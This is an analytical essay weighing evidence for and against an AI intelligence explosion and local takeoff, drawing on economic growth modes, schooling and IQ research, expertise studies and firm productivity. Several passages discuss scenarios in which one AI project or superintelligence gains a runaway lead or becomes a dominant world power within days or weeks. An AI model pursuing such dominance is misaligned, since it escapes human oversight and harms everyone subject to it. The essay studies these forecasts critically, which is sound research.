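The blend contains only two jumps between economies. Hanson adds a third by treating the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode, with a doubling time of 34 million years, but brain size is not a kind of economic output. Both economic jumps exceeded 100-fold, so Laplace's rule of succession gives a 3/4 chance that the next one will too. If 20 out of 20 jumps had exceeded 100-fold, the rule would give 95%. Both figures apply only if there is a next jump.

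The size of the jumps depends on which curve is fitted. The simple sum fits the data almost as well as the blend, with an average error of 1.8% against 1.7%, but it splits the Industrial Revolution into steps of 15-fold and 4-fold. The sum gives a doubling time of about three weeks if the next jump resembles the arrival of farming, and four years if it resembles the most recent step. The data don't show which curve is right, so we can't use them to tell whether to expect weeks or years.

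The data are also thin. According to IEEE Spectrum, the population grew from about 10,000 to 4 million during the two million years of foraging. These two figures are enough to give between eight and nine doublings, or one about every 230,000 years. Hanson cites genetic evidence that is consistent with steady growth in between, but other paths could have led to the same total. One commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, who had built a mathematical model of the same history, wrote that the data are so bad that elaborate mathematics may reveal no more than an informal debate would.

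People also disagree about which history to use. Open Philanthropy describes an economy that has, on average, doubled faster as it has grown. On that reading, growth accelerated more or less continuously, and there may be no separate modes to count. Hanson tried a continuously accelerating curve, a hyperbola, and it fitted much worse, with an average error of 10%. It also predicted an infinite economy in 2004. But a hyperbola is only the simplest curve of this type. A forecaster could instead use the period since 1950, in which growth has been fairly steady, and expect no jump. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* leaves open whether the long acceleration or the recent stagnation is the better guide.

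Growth since Hanson wrote has been slower than the blend implied. In that model, the new economy overtakes the old one in 2020, when the growth rate should be the average of the two modes' rates, or a doubling every 12 to 13 years. By Open Philanthropy's figures, the latest doubling of world output took 19 years, from 2000 to 2019. The economy has not come near the 6.3-year doubling time from which Hanson's forecast of one to two weeks begins.

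The general method does better in a cruder test. Suppose a forecaster in 1700 had today's estimates of earlier growth and expected another jump like the one to farming. She would have predicted a doubling time of 909/246, or just under four years. The real figure has been 15 to 19 years, so she would have been wrong by a factor of four or five, compared with about 50 for a colleague who expected 900-year doublings to continue. She would have been far less accurate on timing. If farming had lasted for nine doublings, as foraging did, industry would have arrived around the year 3200. Hanson also found timing the weaker part of his model. With data only up to 1900, the blend gives almost the same doubling time for industry as with the full data, but it puts the crossover in 2060 instead of 2020.

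Whether the forecast stays within the recorded range depends on whether one measures the growth rate or the size of the jump in it. No economy has ever doubled in four weeks, but a 200-fold jump is between the sizes of the two that Hanson found. Rejecting the forecast only because the resulting growth rate has no precedent would be unfair, since the growth rates that followed the arrival of farming and industry had no precedent either.

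Selection is a more serious problem. Hanson picked these transitions because growth sped up, so they can suggest how large a jump might be, but not how often a promising new technology fails to cause one. He answers this in *Foom Debate, Again*, where he notes that dozens of factors affecting growth have come and gone over the last few million years, and that only three events greatly raised the overall rate. The count is rough, but it includes the failures and implies that jumps are rare.

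The largest gap is the lack of an established cause for the past events. According to IEEE Spectrum's article, nobody knows precisely how or why the Industrial Revolution arose. Hanson suggests in his paper that each mode may become feasible only when the economy reaches a minimum size, but he doesn't test the idea. Elsewhere he attributes the three past events mainly to better ways of sharing innovations.

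His mechanism for the next jump is different. About two-thirds of income in rich countries goes to wages, and factories can make machine workers much faster than parents can raise human ones. This is a serious argument for faster growth, but it doesn't depend on the precedent of farming, and it doesn't lead to a factor of 200. Other bottlenecks would also remain, because an economy that doubles every four weeks has to expand its mines, factories and power supply at about that pace, which takes more than plenty of workers.

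Hanson does offer one clue to the next growth rate, which is that a new mode should exist on a small scale before it takes over. For example, scientific journals were already doubling every 15 years in 1750, when world product took about a century to double. For the next mode he mentions computer hardware, which had been doubling every one to two years. If the whole economy grew that fast, its growth rate would rise around 10-fold.

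A forecast that starts from a mechanism can give quite a different date. *Is a singularity just around the corner* (Hanson, 1998) explains growth by the supply of investment. In the slow mode, people's preference for having things sooner limits how much they invest. In a fast mode, only the world's total wealth limits it. Historical trends in that model put the switch to the fast mode about a century and a half away, whereas Hanson's paper on growth modes from the same year suggests that a switch is likely within a century.

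The series is therefore a reason to take much faster growth seriously, but it gives little support for an estimate of four weeks over one of four years. It also bears only on the output question, since world product measures what people and machines produce.

### Abstraction, not analogy

Hanson calls the series a "useful if weak data-driven prior", meaning a starting estimate that better evidence should revise. He was replying to Yudkowsky's complaint that such arguments turn into "reference class tennis", with each side returning to its own favourite comparison.

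Hanson recommends reasoning from abstractions, general concepts that a community of researchers has tried out on many real problems, and denies that he relies on one true analogy. Economists have a large literature on how economies increase their overall capacity, with concepts such as diminishing returns and complementary inputs. Hanson thinks forecasters should use this literature to decide which past cases AI resembles and which of AI's features matter. He warns that nobody has checked whether newly invented categories pick out anything important. Yudkowsky treats a mind's ability to redesign itself as a basic change, comparable only to the origin of natural selection and the arrival of humans. Hanson accepts that this ability would be new, but he expects one more new factor to make little difference to overall growth unless established concepts give reason to think it is unusually powerful.

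This is good advice, and it fits Bartha's view that an analogy depends on a link that can be stated and examined. But it is a weaker defence of the growth modes than Hanson suggests. He writes in his own paper that, to his knowledge, nobody had formally modelled history as a sequence of such modes before. Exponential growth and the blending formula were standard tools, but the idea that jumps between modes have a typical size was new and rested on two or three examples. Economists have also tested their concepts on economies whose workers could not redesign their own minds, so the literature may be little help in judging the effect of that ability, which is the feature in dispute.

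### The blacksmith who invented industry

Hanson also argues against local takeoff with a comparison to industry. He imagines someone in the year 1000 who has heard that industry is coming, that it will bring great power, and that it involves iron and coal. This person might picture a blacksmith who hammers out an industry in his workshop, carries it into the town square like a sword, and makes everyone obey him. That sounds silly now because we know that industry took thousands of inventions and exists in thousands of places. Hanson thinks it is just as silly to imagine one project inventing a superintelligence, for the same reason as in his "betterness" story.

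Industry spread widely because it consisted of many separate improvements, and the comparison depends on AI improving in the same way. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree about whether it does, so the comparison illustrates Hanson's view without adding evidence for it.

Hanson does have evidence from elsewhere. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes fifteen reasons from Hanson's book on brain emulation. One is the claim that in 60 years of AI research, the overall design of a system had made only a modest difference to its performance. Another is that brains resemble cities and economies, where a mass of useful detail matters more than the overall plan. Muehlhauser agreed with a reader that the works Hanson cites support such claims less strongly than his wording suggests.

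The bottlenecks also differ. A blacksmith could work at only one forge, and teaching his methods to others took years. An AI project can run many copies of its best system at once, and each copy starts with everything the original learned. This weakens the comparison, although the project still has to buy its chips and electricity from the rest of the economy.

The story is also a single case, and its result depends on choosing a blacksmith as the unit. No blacksmith used industry to rule the world, but Britain industrialised early and gained a long lead over most other countries, and European states used industrial weapons and transport to conquer much of Africa and Asia. If an AI project is like a blacksmith, it will be one contributor among thousands. If it is more like a country, it could become one of a few dominant powers, and if it is like a whole continent, the comparison begins to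 support the outcome Hanson considers absurd.

The history of iron and coal shows that a technology can transform the world without giving lasting control to whoever makes the first breakthrough, so the power of superintelligence is not in itself a reason to expect a local takeoff. But this history can't show that a local takeoff is unlikely. For that, Hanson needs evidence that AI advances through a great many small improvements that rivals can copy or buy.

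## What schooling, expertise and differences between people show

Psychologists have tested the intelligence of hundreds of thousands of people at different ages, so individual learning is an unusually well-measured example of increasing capability. The results bear first on what raises a person's ability and whether each gain makes the next one easier.

### What a year of school adds

People who stay in school longer score higher on intelligence tests. School may raise their scores, but clever pupils also tend to stay longer. *How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) pooled 28 studies, with more than 600,000 participants, that tried to separate the two effects.

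Some of the studies checked whether, among people with similar test scores as children, those who then got more education scored higher as adults. Others relied on changes in the law. Between 1955 and 1972 Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, but not everywhere at once, so how long a boy had to stay in school depended partly on where he lived. When these boys took the army's entrance test at about 19, each extra year of school added about 3.7 IQ points to their scores. The remaining studies used birthday cutoffs for starting school. Children born a few weeks apart, on either side of a cutoff, can differ by a full year of schooling, and researchers can adjust for the small difference in age.

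| Method | Participants | Average age at the later test | Gain per extra year of school |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar childhood scores | 51,645 | 63 | 1.2 IQ points |
| Change in the law | 456,963 | 48 | 2.1 IQ points |
| Birthday cutoff | 107,204 | 10 | 5.2 IQ points |

The average IQ is 100, and about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115, so these gains are useful but modest. They also last, since the gain in the studies of legal changes was no smaller at age 71 than at age 18. The figure of 5.2 deserves the least weight, because Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no study that followed those children into adulthood. It also depends on the test, with a gain of 6.2 points on tests of material that schools teach directly and 3.8 on the rest.

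The lowest figure, 1.2, may still be too high. Suppose two ten-year-olds both score 115 and only one later goes to university. Every test score involves some luck, and the child who went on to university is more likely to have scored below her true ability. If she does better at 34, the estimated effect of university will include a difference that already existed at ten. Eriksson, Sorjonen and colleagues (2024), in *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect*, corrected for this in British data and estimated a gain of 0.4 points per year of higher education, with somewhat more in the first two years. They had to assume that an adult numeracy test measures intelligence.

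*Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease* used genetic differences between people as a natural experiment and found that schooling raises intelligence and intelligence leads to more schooling, with effects of similar size. This feedback loop resembles the one in Good's argument, but it is weak. An increase of one standard deviation in schooling (3.6 years) raises intelligence by 0.57 standard deviations. If the effect in the other direction is the same size, a boost to intelligence leads to a second boost about a third as large (0.57 × 0.57), then a third boost about a tenth as large as the first. Even if the loop repeated forever, the total gain would be only about one and a half times the original boost.

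### General ability or separate skills

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarise this pattern with a single statistical factor, called *g*, or general intelligence. If schooling raised *g*, it should raise every score that depends on *g*, whereas if it taught separate skills, only some scores would rise.

Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, tested whether schooling improves general intelligence (*g*) or separate skills. They studied 1,091 people in Scotland, most of whom had taken an intelligence test at 11, and gave them ten tests at about 70. The statistical model that fitted best linked schooling directly to seven of the ten tests, most strongly to memory for stories, and not to *g*. This favours separate skills, but not conclusively, because models with a link to *g*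 also fitted well and seven tests out of ten is a fairly broad improvement. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob could not settle the question with their larger collection of studies, because nearly all of them looked at individual tests.

Experiments with mental training provide clearer evidence. *Cognitive Training* (Gobet and Sala, 2022) combined 14 earlier meta-analyses, covering almost 22,000 people who had trained their memory, played video games, or learned music or chess. The training produced near transfer, which is improvement on closely related tasks, as when algebra helps with geometry. Far transfer, which is improvement on tasks unlike the ones practised, as if algebra helped with Chinese, averaged 0.12 standard deviations in the raw results, or just under two IQ points. It fell to zero when Gobet and Sala corrected for unpublished failures and counted only experiments in which the comparison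 group also did an engaging activity.

The best evidence on the other side comes from an experiment in 31 first-grade classes in Mainz, Germany. Berger, Fehr and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Working-Memory Training on Children's Cognitive and Noncognitive Skills*, gave about half of the 572 children five weeks of daily memory exercises in place of ordinary lessons. Right after the training, only their memory had improved. A year later they were also ahead in geometry, abstract reasoning and self-control, by 0.24 to 0.38 standard deviations, and after three years they were 16 percentage points more likely to enter an academic secondary school. The experiment was large and randomized, and the children didn't know they were in one. But eight of the ten exercises trained memory for shapes and positions, which geometry and the reasoning test also draw on, so some of this transfer may not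 have been very far. *We Can Boost IQ* reports lasting far transfer in an older school experiment and argues that an earlier analysis of it was too cautious because it compared whole classes as well as individual pupils, gave more weight to scores at the end of the training than to a later retest, and, most importantly, measured the gains against the spread of scores before the training. The later retest is the better guide to lasting gains. But pupils in the same class share a teacher, so comparing individuals makes the results look more certain than they are. Using a different measure of spread also changes how many IQ points a gain is worth without changing how much better the pupils did.

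Human learning therefore gives some support to Hanson's doubt that any single change improves all abilities together. If AI systems learned as people do, training one to program would improve it only at programming and a few related tasks. But those tasks are a large part of building the next AI system, so near transfer alone could let each system help build a better one, as an intelligence explosion requires.

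### How people become experts

*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (Kaj Sotala, 2016) reviews research on how experts think. A novice firefighter has to reason through the options, while an experienced one recognises a typical garage fire, knows what to do and what to expect, and notices when something is wrong. In an unfamiliar case, the expert imagines possible actions, for example picturing where a rescue harness would press on a trapped person.

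People build up this knowledge through practice, but only if they find out how well they did. In 1992 the psychologist James Shanteau classed experienced weather forecasters, livestock judges and chess masters as good at their work, but not experienced parole officers, stockbrokers or intelligence analysts. Weather forecasters make the same kind of prediction every day and learn the next day whether they were right, whereas intelligence analysts face a new problem each time and may never learn the answer. Some subjects may also be too irregular for anyone to learn. Philip Tetlock found that highly educated experts did no better at long-range political forecasting than people who read the newspaper.

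Early progress is a poor guide to how far someone will go. *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the careers of top scientists, musicians, athletes and chess players, and found that outstanding young performers and world-class adults are mostly different people. According to RPTU's *Is talented youth nurtured the wrong way?*, the very best had practised more disciplines and improved more gradually when young than those just below them. Everyone in that comparison was already excellent, so it doesn't show that a slow start helps the average beginner, but it is a reason not to assume that rapid early progress will continue.

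### Forty more years of school

Treating the gain from a year of school as a growth rate gives absurd results. If someone with an IQ of 100 stayed in school until 58 instead of leaving at 18, a gain of 2.1 points a year would raise her IQ to 184. The 0.4 points a year that Eriksson and colleagues found for higher education would raise it to 116, and 5.2 points a year would raise it to 308.

The calculation assumes that the gains add up, and Ritchie and Tucker-Drob knew of no rigorous study that had tested this. They expected later years to add less. The three estimates do get smaller from early schooling to university, but the research methods change along with the ages, so the estimates don't show how fast the gains decline. The figure of 2.1 also comes mainly from pupils who would otherwise have left as early as the law allowed, and who may gain more or less than others from an extra year.

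The IQ scale is also a problem, because a score is a rank converted into points on a bell curve and doesn't measure an amount of intelligence. About one person in 76 billion would score 200. Only some eight billion people are alive, so there is nobody to compare a score of 200 with, and a score of 308 has no meaning.

Even with a better scale, progress during the school years would be the wrong thing to extrapolate. Pupils mostly learn what other people already know, and once they catch up with their teachers they can advance only through research, which is slower. School also doesn't change the basic design of the brain. It is most like training a single AI model, whereas developers can change the design from one model to the next.

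### Why clever people don't make themselves cleverer

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks that the lives of clever people are evidence against an intelligence explosion. In a 2013 post for Econlib, he observed that adults with high IQs don't usually get smarter over time, and that even those who spend their lives studying intelligence don't seem to. He asked, "If they can't do it, who can?" He added that self-reinforcing processes level off in the real world. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang makes the related argument, in the essay "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter", that a very intelligent person would not know how to raise anyone's intelligence, including their own.

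The observation is mostly right. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* (Lövdén, Fratiglioni and colleagues, 2020) reports that reasoning, speed and memory start to decline by middle age, although vocabulary and knowledge keep growing. People who start with higher ability or have more education don't reliably decline more slowly. In the growth equation, a higher level of A hardly improves its later rate of change.

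Caplan's readers gave two incompatible replies. Some said that people make themselves more intelligent, for instance by learning how to study. Others made Yudkowsky's point that people have no effective way to modify their brains, whereas an AI might be able to rewrite its own code. The second reply is stronger, as research on schooling shows. To find out whether school raises general ability, Ritchie and colleagues relied on a test from 1947 and others from 2004 to 2007. They could not observe the same child both with and without an extra year of school. AI developers can train two models that differ in one respect, test both and keep the better one.

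By the standards of the expertise research, anyone trying to raise human intelligence works under terrible conditions, because results take decades and nobody gets a second attempt on the same brain. That is enough to explain why clever people fail at it, but the explanation doesn't apply to AI. People have also repeatedly built better AI systems without being able to raise their own IQs. Good's argument requires a machine that is skilled at AI research, whether or not it could also improve a brain.

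Part of Caplan's argument still holds. Even with access to a system, a cleverer AI would need experiments to find out which changes would improve it. Those experiments take chips and time, and the easy improvements may run out. Caplan could be right that the process levels off, but the fact that clever adults have failed to improve their brains isn't evidence about how soon that would happen.

### What differences in ability predict

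The output question is what people can do with greater ability. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth has followed more than 5,000 exceptionally able people identified between 1972 and 1997. Sotala cites results from the study that compare groups within the top 1% of ability.

| Group | Earned a doctorate | Tenure at a top-50 US university | Earned a patent |
|---|---|---|---|
| General population | 1% | | 1% |
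| Lowest quarter of the top 1% | 20% | 0.4% | 3.8% |
| Highest quarter of the top 1% | 32% | 3% | 7.5% |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | | | 19% |

Differences in ability evidently still matter even among very able people. Ability may not explain all of the differences in outcomes, since families, schools and ambition may differ too. Tenure also overstates the benefit to the world, because the number of posts at the top 50 universities is roughly fixed. When one person gets a post, someone else doesn't, and making everyone cleverer wouldn't create more posts. Patents are a better sign of added output, though about four-fifths of even the most able group had none.

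Ability has a smaller direct effect on income. *Multivariable two-sample Mendelian randomization estimates of the effects of intelligence and education* used genetic differences to estimate the effect of each while holding the other constant. An extra 15 IQ points (one standard deviation) raised the chance of a household income above £18,000 by 5.2 percentage points, and above £52,000 by 4.7 points. The corresponding effects of education were two to nearly seven times as large. Intelligence also helps people get more education, so its total effect is larger than these figures, but much of the benefit seems to come through what people have studied and the qualifications they hold.

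None of this shows what happens when someone's intelligence goes up. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob knew of no study that had tested whether the IQ points people gain from school bring the same benefits as the points they would have had anyway. If school improves particular skills without raising *g*, the benefits could be quite different.

### People of very high IQ

Chollet argues that intelligence alone brings little power. In the essay that MIRI's reply quotes, he writes that if the brain mattered most, people with IQs far outside the normal range would solve problems thought unsolvable and take over the world. Since they don't, he expects that an AI with a superhuman brain, placed in a human body today, would achieve about as much as a clever person. He also points out that a gifted child 10,000 years ago would have learned a language of fewer than 5,000 words and never seen writing, and so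 would have had little to apply the gift to.

The patent figures count against part of Chollet's argument, his claim that exceptional people don't achieve in proportion to their intelligence. On the usual scale, the lowest quarter of the top 1% have IQs of about 136, and the top 1 in 10,000 have IQs of 156 or more. The second group's scores are about 15% higher, but its members are five times as likely to have a patent. IQ only ranks people, though, so nobody can say how much achievement would be in proportion to a given score. Chollet is plainly right that no exceptionally intelligent person has taken over the world.

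Yudkowsky replies that people differ too little for their lives to show what a very different mind could do. Einstein's brain was not 100 times larger than other people's or 10,000 times faster, and it could not have contained complicated new machinery. If a mental ability needed ten genes, each carried by half the population, only one person in 1,024 would have all ten. That is too few for natural selection to favour the genes for their combined effect. Complicated abilities therefore have to rest on genes that almost everyone shares, so human brains have the same basic design with small variations.

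Yudkowsky's reply is a good reason not to treat the cleverest human as an upper limit. An observer who had studied only chimpanzees could have used Chollet's reasoning to conclude that no human would ever reach the Moon. But the reply doesn't show how much a bigger difference in brains would achieve. Achievement rises with ability across the narrow range found in humans, and the human evidence doesn't show what happens above that range.

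### The human range in chess

Yudkowsky's picture of people as nearly identical seems at first to conflict with how much they differ at chess. In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Magnus Vinding criticises a common diagram of intelligence that puts a village idiot at 90, an average person at 98, Einstein at 100 and future AI hundreds of points higher. In chess, the human range is much larger than the gap between the best human and perfect play. Almost 2,600 Elo points separate a beginner, rated about 300, from Magnus Carlsen's human record of 2,882, while only about 700 separate Carlsen from perfect play, at around 3,600. Computers also took more than four decades to get from beating a novice to beating the world champion, and computing power increased a millionfold in that time.

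However, much of that range comes from practice. A beginner rated 300 and the same person after ten years of study have the same brain design, so a wide range of skill is compatible with Yudkowsky's claim that human brain designs hardly vary. The range is also weak evidence about general ability. *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) reports that chess masters are more intelligent than average, but that better experiments show less evidence that chess lessons improve children's other abilities.

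How far people are from the ceiling is also specific to chess. A game with fixed rules and a best possible result has a ceiling that people can get close to. Speed at arithmetic has no such ceiling, and the whole human range is tiny next to the billions of operations a second that an ordinary computer performs. Vinding accepts that chess is a limited game and claims only that it casts doubt on the idea that the human range is narrow. Chess does cast doubt on that idea for skills that people can practise for years with good feedback.

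Being close to the ceiling also protects a player less than it might seem. A player rated 700 points below an opponent scores about 1.5%, or three draws and no wins in 100 games. If the same were true of business or war, the best humans could be near the limit of what is possible and still lose almost every time.

### How far beyond people

Sotala uses the research on expertise to estimate how far AI could exceed human ability, and how quickly. Human experts can picture only about three causes and six steps at once, but even that can be enough for a decent forecast. One professor predicted fairly accurately how Poland's economy would respond to the end of socialism, using only inflation, unemployment and the exchange rate. His main mistake was to expect the government to close unproductive factories faster than it did.

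More careful thinking brings large gains. In a forecasting tournament that Tetlock helped run, the best amateurs, known as superforecasters, did better than professional analysts with access to secret information. Their predictions 300 days ahead were more accurate than other participants' predictions 100 days ahead. At the end of the first year, they were as accurate as someone who always gives a 65% chance to what actually happens, compared with 57% for the others. A year later, the superforecasters' figure was 81%. Sotala infers that an AI able to consider many more causes at once could do better still, and that perhaps it wouldn't need to consider vastly more.

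He also argues that human brains are unlikely to be near the point where more intelligence stops helping. The size of the birth canal and the brain's energy supply limit how large a brain can grow, and neurons can send signals only so fast. These limits have nothing to do with how useful further intelligence would be, so it would be a coincidence if they held human intelligence at the point where more would stop helping.

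This is a sound argument that AI could go well beyond people, but it doesn't establish how far or how soon. Sotala concludes that an AI could plausibly become a dominant power within days or weeks, because he found no practical minimum for the time it would need. Failing to find a minimum is a weak reason to expect a short time, and his own evidence suggests that waiting for feedback would cause delays. Superforecasters improved over two years in which they kept learning how their predictions had turned out. A larger mental model has to be checked against facts, and some of those facts don't exist until events have happened.

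Sotala answers that much of the feedback is already on record. Chess players learn more from guessing the moves in old grandmaster games than from playing, and an AI could study recorded conversations in the same way, many at a time. He accepts that physics would probably need new experiments. Gains should therefore be fastest where an AI can check its own answers, as in mathematics and programming, and slower where the answer takes years to arrive. For example, a superintelligence learning to make parole decisions would, like a parole officer, have to wait to see whether released prisoners reoffended, unless it had already learned enough from past cases.

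## What firms and other organisations show

A company can hire people who have each learned part of what it needs to know, so it doesn't have to wait decades for one person to learn it all. This is why Hanson calls any ordinary corporation a superintelligence of sorts. His interviewer, Richard Hanania, gave the example of Walmart, which runs stores around the world and stocks millions of products, more than any one person could keep track of. Companies have also long tried to improve themselves, without anything like an intelligence explosion.

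### Are firms superintelligences?

*Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sets out the comparison in more detail. Organisations have goals and are often far better than individuals at reaching them. Like the machine in Good's loop, many can make themselves better still, by raising money to hire analysts, buy computers and pay for AI research.

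The post quotes Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI, who objects that a company may be better than most people at digging oil wells, but no company is at least as good as people at everything, including music and mathematics. The post replies that only the skills relevant to an organisation's goals should count, but by that standard a chess program would also be a superintelligence. A company can hire a novelist, but her novel will be about as good as the one she would have written alone, so it isn't true that firms greatly exceed human performance in nearly all mental work.

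A reader of AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* suggests another test, which is whether to trust a decision that looks like a mistake. An ordinary player should assume that a strong chess program's odd-looking move is right, but nobody should assume the same about a company's decisions. Share prices often jump when a company fires its chief executive, because investors recognised long before the board acted that keeping the executive was a mistake.

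Firms are therefore poor examples of superintelligence, but good examples of systems that are more capable than a person and try to become more so. Hanson argues that they improve slowly because people already use everything available to improve everything else, and investors put money wherever improvement is cheapest, until an extra dollar earns about the same everywhere. Rapid improvement in one place would require finding a much easier way of doing something important. If he is right, firms should have few easy improvements left.

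### Learning curves

Firms get better at making a product as they make more of it. Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* traces research on this effect in aircraft production back to T. P. Wright in 1936. In the usual equation, the Qth unit costs aQ^b, where a is the cost of the first unit and b is a negative number that determines how fast costs fall.

Suppose the first unit costs $1,000 and the cost per unit falls by 20% each time total output doubles. Then b is −0.32. A thousandfold rise in output is about ten doublings, and 0.8 multiplied by itself ten times is 0.107, so the thousandth unit costs about $110.

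| Total units made | Cost of the latest unit | Time needed at 100 units a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 | A few days |
| 100 | $227 | 1 year |
| 1,000 | $108 | 10 years |
| 10,000 | $52 | 100 years |

At a steady rate of production, the first year brings a larger saving than the next 99 years combined. Halving the cost takes 3.1 doublings of total output, an 8.6-fold increase. To keep each halving from taking longer than the last, the firm would have to multiply its rate of production by 8.6 after each one, and customers would have to buy everything it made. Demand rarely grows that fast, so a firm on this curve improves more slowly than exponentially.

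A steeper curve would change the result. If cost halved with every doubling of output, a factory with a fixed budget could produce twice as fast after each halving, which would be enough for exponential improvement. A forecaster therefore can't infer from the existence of a learning curve alone whether progress will speed up or slow down. They also need to know how steep the curve is and how much faster experience accumulates after each improvement.

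### Improvements that firms leave unused

Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2013), in *Does management matter?*, tested whether better management would make firms more productive, using 17 textile firms around Mumbai with 28 plants in total. The firms were large by Indian standards, with about 270 employees on average. Yet many plants had no proper system for storing yarn, and about 19% of factory workers spent their time checking for defects and mending them.

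Consultants spent about 15 days studying each plant and gave every firm a list of recommendations. They then spent about 60 more days at each plant owned by 11 randomly chosen firms, helping managers introduce 38 practices that are standard in Europe, Japan and the United States, such as recording defects every day and keeping the floor tidy. The other six firms got only light advice after the initial study.

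In the plants that received the extra help, productivity rose by 17% in the first year. According to IPA's *Impact of Management Consulting on Firm Productivity in India*, defects fell by about half, output rose by 9.4%, and profits rose by an estimated $325,000 per plant per year. The sample is small and comes from one industry in one city, so the figures are uncertain. But because the firms were chosen at random, the better results are unlikely to have come from firms that were already improving.

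Hanson's explanation fits these firms badly. They could have made large gains with methods that competitors abroad had used for decades. Bloom and his co-workers think the main obstacle was information, since some managers had never heard of the practices and others didn't believe they would be profitable. The comparison firms also had the consultants' recommendations, so a written list was evidently not enough. Competition didn't force the badly run firms to close either, because better-run firms could not expand beyond what their directors had time to supervise.

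Large gaps exist in rich countries too. *What Determines Productivity?* (Syverson, 2010) compares American factories within narrowly defined industries. On average, a factory at the 90th percentile made 1.92 times as much as one at the 10th percentile from the same measured inputs. In China and India the ratio was more than five. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Dispersion Statistics on Productivity* (2024) compares factories at the 75th and 25th percentiles. The ratio of their output per hour rose from 2.3 in 1987 to 2.6 in 2021. Some of this gap reflects better equipment, and some reflects higher prices, because the statistics measure output by revenue.

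Firms therefore improve slowly in large part because they fail to find and adopt improvements that already exist. An AI system that read everything and acted on it could avoid this. But a firm gets the 17% gain from adopting best practice only once. After that, it has to discover something new to improve further.

Syverson also reports that a factory typically keeps 60% to 80% of its productivity lead, measured in logarithms, from one year to the next. At 70%, a factory that is 50% more productive than average will be 33% ahead a year later and 7% ahead after five years. For a lead to grow by itself, as it does in a local takeoff, the share kept each year would have to exceed 100%. Errors in the data make leads seem to fade faster than they do, and an average can hide a few firms that do keep pulling ahead, but rivals usually catch up.

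### Forgetting and copying

Firms can also lose what they have learned. *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (Argote, Beckman and Epple, 1990) used evidence from American shipyards in the Second World War and found that knowledge gained through production fades quickly, so a firm's total past output overstates what it still knows. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (Thompson, 2007) went back to the original records in the National Archives and found much less forgetting than earlier studies had reported.

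Research on aircraft production is similarly divided. Benkard found evidence of forgetting when Lockheed built its L-1011 airliner. The Minneapolis Fed describes a study of the L-1011 and the MD-80, which found that costs rose slightly after strikes and soon returned to normal. But supervisors kept the lines going during the strikes, so the study shows only that a factory recovers quickly if its supervisors stay.

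*Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) revisited the Indian plants nine years after the experiment began. The plants that had received help had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, but were still well ahead of the comparison plants. People at the plants often blamed managers leaving and directors not having enough time. Hiring and firing had explained little of the forgetting in the shipyards, so who leaves may matter more than how many people do.

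Few of the practices had spread to other firms in the study, though many had spread between plants of the same firm. Even within a firm, copying is often incomplete. *What Drives Differences in Management?* (Brynjolfsson, Foster and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 32,000 American factories and found that 40% of the variation in management practices was between factories with the same owner. Owners have every reason to copy what works from one factory to another, and no patent or trade secret prevents them. Good management evidently depends on habits and local knowledge that are hard to write down.

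### How well minds add up

Groups usually do better than individuals on mental tasks, but extra members don't always help. AI Impacts describes a 1952 experiment with puzzles like Twenty Questions, in which groups beat individuals but groups of four did no better than pairs. In a 2010 experiment with a wider range of tasks, a group's success depended more on how well its members coordinated than on their average intelligence or that of the cleverest member.

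In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, played one game over the internet against a World team that anyone could join. More than 50,000 people did. Each side had a day for each move. Four young experts suggested moves to the World team, its members argued on a public forum, and the team played whichever move won the most votes. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months.

The World team played far better than its typical member would have alone. A club player rated 1,500 could expect to score about one point in 2,400 games against Kasparov, who was rated about 2,850, and would rarely last long enough to challenge him. But the team still lost, even with 50,000 players and a day for each move. A vote selects the most popular move, which may not be the best. Players also can't combine their unfinished calculations, and a long plan fails if the next day's voters don't follow it.

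One game can't measure how much weaker the World team was, because even a slightly weaker player often loses. Kasparov also had the unusual advantage of being able to read his opponents' forum, which he later admitted doing. The game does prove that numbers and time don't guarantee victory over a single expert. But chess is especially hard to divide among many people. The World would easily have won a contest to check 50,000 separate positions in a day.

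Firms face the same difficulty in work that people can't do separately. Ten people form 45 pairs who may need to talk, and 100 people form 4,950. Companies avoid most of those conversations by putting managers in between, but then messages take longer and lose detail. Luis Bettencourt and Geoffrey West examined more than 23,000 listed companies and found that profit per employee falls as the number of employees rises. This is evidence of diminishing returns, although profit per employee is a poor measure of what an organisation can do. One reader of the LessWrong post cited the finding against the comparison with AI, and another replied that organisations "rule the world anyway".

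### Engelbart's tool builders

All of these firms improved themselves while mainly working to make cloth, ships or aircraft. In his debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson looked for a group that had made self-improvement its main purpose. He imagined a company called UberTool, which would use its tools to make better tools and keep the results to itself until it could take over most industries. Hanson and Yudkowsky both discussed Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, as the closest real example.

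In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to make people better at intellectual work, including designing computer tools. By 1968 his team had a working system, and he demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing, email and hypertext to a thousand computer professionals. If a head start and using tools to build better tools were enough for a runaway lead, his team should have had one. Instead it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Its tools had not made it extraordinarily productive, even at improving tools. Hanson's explanation is that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

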